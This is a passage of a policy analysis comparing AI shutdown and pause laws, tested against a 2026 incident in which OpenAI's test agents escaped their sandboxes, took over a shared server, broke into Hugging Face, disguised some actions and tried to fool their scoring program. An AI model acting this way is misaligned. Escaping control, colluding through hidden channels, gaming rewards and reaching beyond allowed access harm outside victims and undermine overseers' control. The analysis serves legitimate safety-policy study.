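The AI Kill Switch Act provides faster review but no set way for an order to end. A company can petition the Secretary of Homeland Security within 48 hours, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the petition counts as denied, so an overworked agency can keep an order in place without considering the company's case. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington without waiting for an answer. But the order never expires, and the bill does not tell the Secretary to lift it once the company has fixed the problem. The Secretary could presumably lift it anyway, but the company would have no clear right to that. Adding the FRONTIER Act's provisions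 on expiry and rescission would fix this.

California would use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, UA.News reports. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction while the order was in effect. After every order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance. Neither federal bill has a close equivalent to that last step. It would produce some of the evidence that is missing for most existing pause powers if the office examined whether the order was justified as well as what the company did wrong.

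The EU's procedure is better suited to a problem that develops over months. The Commission can shorten or skip the usual response period in urgent cases, but it "requests" measures and enforces them mainly through fines, so it has no obvious way to shut down a model overnight if the company refuses.

Penalties are heavy under all three detailed texts. Violating a FRONTIER Act order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. A developer that defied a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million for a single continuing violation, and might never get to argue in court that the order was wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act allows penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order and $2 million for failing to maintain the ability to shut down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under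 new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Act requires an opportunity for a hearing before a penalty is imposed. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The exclusivity clause

The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, so it might apply to a threatening phone call as well as a formal letter.

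The clause applies only when catastrophic risk is a ground for the government's action. The Commerce Department could argue that the clause did not cover its June letter to Anthropic, because the letter cited foreign military intelligence, which is an ordinary export concern and not an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic could reply that officials were really worried about a cyber weapon. Anthropic would be helped by the clause's wording, which covers actions based only "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, but a judge would still have to work out why the government had acted.

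The clause therefore gives officials a reason to claim a smaller danger than they fear, because that would free them from the hearing, the deadlines and the duty to lift the order. Congress could close this gap by covering every federal restriction on a frontier model, but it would also block export controls and consumer-protection orders unrelated to a catastrophe. A narrower fix would require any agency that stops a whole model, on any ground, to state its reasons and offer a prompt hearing.

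Oddly, a developer can sue immediately under the exclusivity clause if it receives an improper order, but must wait for a final order if it receives a proper provisional one. Developers would therefore have good reason to argue that an order did not qualify as a provisional order, because this could get them before a judge weeks earlier.

The clause could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act if both became law. The FRONTIER Act bars other laws from authorising such restrictions unless they expressly refer to it, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. An order under that Act might survive if it were based purely on a past incident, but not if it were based largely on the fear of a worse one. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying in one sentence which law prevails.

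The exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, so it does not apply to California. The bill separately bars states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting, but it does not list emergency shutdowns. A California shutdown power would therefore probably survive, but the report's proposals for licensed auditors and faster incident reports probably would not. Without them, the state would lack much of the information it would need to use the shutdown power well.

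### The debate over these powers

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement posted by Capitol Releases, though he saw flaws he wanted its sponsors to fix. Supporters and critics of a pause power disagree more about who should decide to stop an AI system, and how soon someone else should check that decision, than about whether a system might one day need stopping.

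#### Political misuse

The President can fire a Secretary of Commerce, and a governor's officials answer to the governor, so any order they issue could raise suspicions of political punishment, as the June order did. Roll Call reports that Lieu supports legislation because he thinks the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. On this view, a written procedure also protects companies, because officials without one will improvise.

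The FRONTIER Act provides some protection by requiring the Secretary to send Congress a copy of each order within three days and report twice a year on the use of the power. But the public would see only final orders, renewals and rescissions. A provisional order that lapsed could stay secret, and a court might never review it. Publishing provisional orders, with the redactions the bill already allows for final ones, would add very little burden.

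The exception for constitutional claims might not help a developer that believed it was being punished for its politics. The exception preserves claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution, but a retaliation claim concerns one particular order. Courts usually want very clear wording before deciding that Congress has barred a constitutional claim, so the developer might still get a hearing. But it could spend much of the 45 days arguing about whether the court could hear the claim.

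President Trump wants to speed up AI development because of competition from China, and he described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", CalMatters reports. This broader objection is to slowing the whole industry, and it has less force against stopping one dangerous model for a few weeks. It would matter more if officials used the power often, or if companies delayed releases because they could not predict its use.

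#### Customers who depend on a model

The June order also affected Anthropic's customers, including Legion LegalTech. A hospital or power company might have a more urgent complaint, since switching off a model it relies on could itself put people at risk.

The AI Kill Switch Act addresses part of this objection. It would require the company to tell users about an order as far as practicable. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure, and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version, when it writes its rules on shutdown capability. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary exempt particular users but does not require anyone to ask them what they need. Only the developer can request a hearing or apply for rescission, and it may not know that a hospital in another state uses its model through a third company's software. Letting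 affected users request a narrow exemption, and answering them within a day or two, would deal with the worst cases without delaying the order.

#### Thin technical evidence

Officials may have little reliable evidence when they act, as in the dispute over Fable 5. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little to establish the office that would carry it out. The bill defines the Under Secretary as someone the Secretary appoints, and makes that person responsible for rules, licences and incident reports. Without enough skilled staff, the Secretary would have to rely on private inspectors, rival companies or the developer itself.

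The bill's supporters can point to the inspectors' access and the 72-hour referrals, which would give the government more information than it had in June. They can also argue that a provisional order exists to allow time for testing. That second argument is convincing if someone does the testing. A deadline of perhaps 10 days for a preliminary technical assessment would make the Secretary start the work, and would give the hearing technical findings to examine as well as the suspicion that prompted the order.

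#### Waiting for a judge

The best argument for delaying court review is that emergencies move quickly, and that on the second day a judge would have only a preliminary determination to review. In its summary of the bill, Trahan's office emphasises the hearing, at which the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. A developer would have a decision from that hearing by day 40.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government emergency authority to order a shutdown when a serious incident occurs, and would let the company challenge the order in court on the first day. An early lawsuit need not slow the government down, because the order would remain in force unless a judge suspended it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued for this kind of emergency authority in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

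Courts have also handled technical emergencies this quickly. In Dow Chemical's 1979 lawsuit, the judge heard witnesses and ruled 43 days after EPA's emergency suspension, which stayed in force throughout. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might still be waiting at that point for permission to file its case.

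## Testing the designs on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. OpenAI and outside researchers have since published enough to show what OpenAI's staff knew on each date, so the incident is a good test of when different pause powers would have let a regulator step in.

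The comparison is hypothetical because the FDA and the NRC have no authority over AI tests, and both House bills came too late to apply to the incident. The House's copy of the FRONTIER Act is dated July 22, nine days after the break-in ended. The analysis below assumes that each power already existed and applied to AI developers, and that OpenAI's models were large enough to fall under both bills.

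### What people knew at the time

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and had put each agent in its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But all the agents got software from one shared internal server. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes how agents misused that server for weeks before the break-in.

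| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents in training used the server to leave each other messages and reach the internet | One OpenAI team saw some of this |
| June 27 | An alarm led staff to the hacking test, where agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems | OpenAI's responders, who let the test continue |
| July 5 | After the server crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI's responders |
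| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs | OpenAI |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by July 16 at the latest |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI system | The public |
| July 19–20 | A new alarm led OpenAI to stop the tests and link its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
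| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 crash did not know about the message board. The company's responders had found it eight days before the crash. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

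About 1,200 agents used the message board during the July tests, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff at METR and a researcher at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code and some data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the models and data the company offers to the public.

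### When a regulator could have acted

| Trigger | With everything OpenAI's staff knew | With public information only | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold for missing information | Late May | July 21 | Finding out about the problem |
| NRC's adequate evidence | July 5, perhaps June 27 | July 21 | Finding out about the problem |
| AI Kill Switch Act's listed incidents | July 20, if at all | July 21, if at all | Exclusions for tests and internal models |
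| FRONTIER Act's imminent catastrophic risk | Doubtful throughout July | Doubtful throughout July | Severity, and later imminence |

#### Missing information and adequate evidence

An AI version of the clinical hold would presumably require the developer to file a plan showing that its sandboxes work. By late May, agents were reaching the internet without permission, so OpenAI's plan would have been wrong, and OpenAI could not have said how far the problem went. The regulator could have put the tests on hold until OpenAI explained how the agents were getting out, without needing to predict an attack.

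The NRC's standard requires reasonably trustworthy information that action is necessary. On July 5, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of a shared server, and a sworn statement from one responder would probably have met that standard. The case on June 27 was weaker, because the responders may not yet have known that agents controlled the server, but they did know that agents were using it to get into places where the agents did not belong.

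From July 16 there was good evidence that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face, but a regulator could not serve an order without knowing whose system it was. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not name an owner. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, and on July 20 it told OpenAI that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. A regulator that collected reports from victims might have reached OpenAI first, depending on when Hugging Face noticed that name.

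#### The AI Kill Switch Act

By July 20 it was clear that the agents had pursued a goal OpenAI did not intend, which is one of the incidents the bill lists. But the bill excludes structured testing, so Anadolu Agency doubted that the attack would have activated it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could reply that a test is no longer controlled once the agents have left the sandbox and entered another company's systems. That reading seems more sensible, though a court might disagree.

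Under the bill, the Secretary probably could not have stopped the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI used it only for internal research and never meant to release it. The bill would probably have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, because it was on the market.

The bill's list also includes hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism, and the evidence for this is mixed. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The agents were mainly trying to deceive the scoring program, so the Secretary would have had to argue that a scoring program counts as a monitoring mechanism.

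#### The FRONTIER Act

The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. These are two of the three kinds of conduct in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, and the Secretary of Commerce could have proved both on July 20. The obstacle was the bill's severity threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage.

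Nothing on that scale had happened. Fortune (2026) reported experts' estimates that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the attack. The higher figure is 1.5% of the bill's minimum, and it is an investigation cost, not property damage.

The Secretary could have argued that the next attack might be much worse. The NotPetya cyberattack, which spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. But its makers designed it to spread and destroy data, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. A swarm of agents trying to pass a test could still disable a hospital by accident, but the Secretary would have had little evidence of how likely that was.

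Imminence became harder to show once OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, but it was still possible, because the Secretary could reasonably have doubted that the danger was over. That day, agents using a different internal model regained control of the server with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI did not finish shutting down the research model's family until July 23, and on July 29 it found another copy still running.

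Stronger evidence of severity appeared in August, but it concerned another model, Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Together with July's evidence that agents could escape from OpenAI's tests, this finding might have supported an order covering Astra, unless the company's new safeguards had already reduced the risk enough.

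A minimum of $1 billion of harm makes sense for an order to withdraw a popular product, but it rules out orders that would cost a company little. Suppose that halting one hacking test for two weeks would have cost OpenAI $5 million, and another escape would have cost its victims $50 million. The formula for weighing the two errors would then justify a halt if the chance of another escape was above 9%. The chance was surely higher than that on July 6, the day after staff found agents in control of the server. The bill could allow short halts to internal tests at a much lower level of harm.

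### The FRONTIER Act's deadlines

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. "Loss of control" of a model counts, but the bill does not define the term. OpenAI's report would have been due on July 8, three days before the break-in, if the July 5 discovery qualified. If only the attack on Hugging Face qualified, the report would have been due on July 23, two days after OpenAI told the public.

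OpenAI could have argued that July 5 was an ordinary security problem, in which agents had misused a flaw in another company's software. A clearer definition would include any unauthorised internet access by an agent in training or testing. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days to report an incident. Even if its exclusions did not apply, a report on the July 5 discovery would have been due on July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

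Suppose the Secretary had found enough risk to serve a provisional order on July 20. OpenAI would have had until July 30 to request a hearing, and the order would have lapsed by September 3. A final order issued that day could have lasted until December 2.

The time METR and Redwood needed for their research suggests that 45 days is about the right length. The researchers first arrived at OpenAI on July 29 and expected to spend two days there, but they needed six days over three visits, partly because OpenAI had to supply more complete data. Their findings came out on August 26, which would have left the Secretary eight days to use them in a final order.

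The Secretary could have had less time than that. If OpenAI had requested a hearing on July 20 and the Secretary had taken the full 30 days to decide, the provisional order would have ended on August 26, the day the findings came out. To avoid this, a regulator would need to get independent researchers into the company in the first week.

### What OpenAI paused voluntarily

OpenAI's first pause was too short. It took the server offline on July 5 and resumed hacking tests on July 7, after fixing the flaws it had found. Its later pauses went much further:

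- It began stopping the hacking test on July 19 and blocked it completely the next day.
- It stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on July 25.
- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, reported.
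- It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

The two training pauses were only partly a response to the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives Astra's hacking ability as a separate reason, and according to Fortune, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It is therefore unclear what OpenAI would have done without the concerns about Astra.

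Forkast reported that OpenAI had restarted some lower-risk training of Astra while the largest run was still on hold. Under the new terms, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, software monitors the agents and is meant to alert staff to a concern within 30 minutes. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. These terms apply to reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

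The 30-minute rule is the most useful of these terms for drafting a pause power. On June 27, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, the work stops when there is doubt, which is reasonable because interrupting a test for an hour does little harm. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors.

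OpenAI alone decided when to end each pause, as AMVAC could have done with DCPA. A regulator could have adopted OpenAI's terms in an order, and OpenAI would then have needed the regulator's agreement to relax them.

### How much depended on OpenAI's own reports

OpenAI told the maker of the server software about a flaw on July 6, but its technical report does not mention telling any government agency about the warning signs. Its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026), initially named only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later the company added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. OpenAI first described the message board publicly at a security conference on August 5, about ten weeks after one of its teams saw agents using it.

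Some of this delay was probably unavoidable, because investigators had to reconstruct the actions of hundreds of agents. Drug companies also need time to find out what made a patient ill, but the FDA requires them to report before they are certain. A sponsor generally has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, and 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

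Drug trials also have more witnesses. If a patient collapses, a doctor outside the company usually sees it first and must tell the sponsor. The hospital's ethics board may hear about it too. When agents left their sandboxes in May, only OpenAI's staff and software could have detected it. The victim of the July attack was the first outsider to detect it.

A clinical hold would have depended least on OpenAI's willingness to report a problem, because a developer could not start the test without filing a plan. But OpenAI could have filed an honest plan in April and then not reported what happened in May, so the regulator would still have needed incident reports or inspections. The NRC sends its own inspectors to power stations, but at Davis-Besse it relied on FirstEnergy's misleading account.

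The FRONTIER Act's private inspectors might have helped more than its 72-hour deadline. An inspector with continuing access to OpenAI's records could have read about the June 27 alarm within days and asked why the test was still running. The AI Kill Switch Act would have no comparable inspectors watching for a first incident, so the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had to learn of it mainly from the developer, victims and the press.

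### What the order should have stopped, and what should have lifted it

The best time for an order was July 6, when the tests were already stopped. The regulator could have told OpenAI not to resume any test that combined reduced safeguards with access to a shared server. That order would almost certainly have prevented the break-in, because the agents responsible came from tests that OpenAI started on or after July 7.

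The order should have covered every model in those tests. An order naming only the main research model would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal model that took control of the server on July 19. The order should also have covered training in which agents used tools and could reach the same server, because the first escapes happened in training. Training without tools could have continued.

The case for stopping customers from using GPT-5.6 Sol was much weaker. Their version had its safeguards on, and OpenAI's later experiments suggested that the usual instructions and controls made this kind of attack over 100 times less likely. Because that figure came from OpenAI, the regulator should have had an outside party check it, but service could have continued in the meantime.

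Fixing the known flaw should not have been enough to lift the order. OpenAI did that on July 5 and 6, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. An FDA-style hold that listed only the first flaw could have ended just as quickly. The regulator should instead have asked for evidence that the whole arrangement worked:

- outside testers, using models at least as capable as those involved, had tried to escape from the rebuilt sandboxes and failed;
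- staff had stopped staged escapes in time;
- OpenAI could find and shut down every copy of a named model, including any like the one it overlooked until July 29.

Before letting OpenAI resume training the research model, the regulator should also have wanted to know why the model behaved as it did, since rebuilding a server does not change what a model has learned. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more common during training because agents sometimes earned rewards that way.

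The first explanation may also be wrong. On July 21, OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, and that many of them already had a way to produce the answers. A condition requiring OpenAI to hide the solutions better would not have addressed the main reason for the attack.

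The METR investigation alone could not have justified lifting an order. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the published version, and the investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. According to The Decoder, METR has since said a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of training data and the ability to run every model involved. A regulator could require all of this as a condition of restarting the research model.

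The regulator should not require proof that no agent will ever escape, just as the Atomic Energy Commission did not require zero risk from reactors. Developers also learn what their models can do from hacking tests, so a long ban would leave both OpenAI and the regulator without knowing what the next model can do.
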